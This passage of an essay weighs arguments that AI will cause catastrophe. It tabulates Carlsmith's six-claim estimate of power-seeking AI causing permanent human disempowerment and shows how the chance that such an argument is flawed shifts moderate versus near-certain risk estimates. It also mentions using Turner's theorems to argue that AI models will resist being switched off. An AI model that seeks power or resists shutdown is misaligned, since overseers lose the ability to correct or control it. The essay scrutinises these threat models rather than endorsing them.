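Long arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe deserve the same treatment. One of the most careful is Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six claims, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build advanced AI agents by 2070 | 65% |
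| They will have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some unsafe ones will seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This will grow until people permanently lose power | 40% |
| That will be a catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised the estimate to over 10%. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, for example because it divides the future into the wrong stages. If the risk would be 10% in that case, the overall risk is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 10%, or 6.5%. If the risk would instead be 1%, the overall risk is 3.8%. The possibility of a flaw hardly changes an estimate like this one because the estimate is not extreme.

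A possible flaw in the argument matters much more to someone who is nearly certain. If an argument gives a 95% chance of catastrophe but has a 30% chance of being flawed, the overall risk falls to about 70%, assuming the risk is 10% if the argument is flawed, or to about 67%, assuming it is 1%. The 30% is invented, since nobody has measured how often such arguments fail. But anyone who remains 95% confident of catastrophe has to believe either that a flaw is very unlikely or that there is strong separate evidence of danger.

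Many of these arguments also depend on formal results. Someone who uses Turner's theorems to argue that AI models will resist being switched off has to show that real models resemble the agents in the theorems, just as a developer with a safety proof has to show that the world resembles the model in the proof. If the person using Turner's theorems cannot show this, their argument gives little reason to expect a catastrophe, but its failure does not show that AI models are safe.
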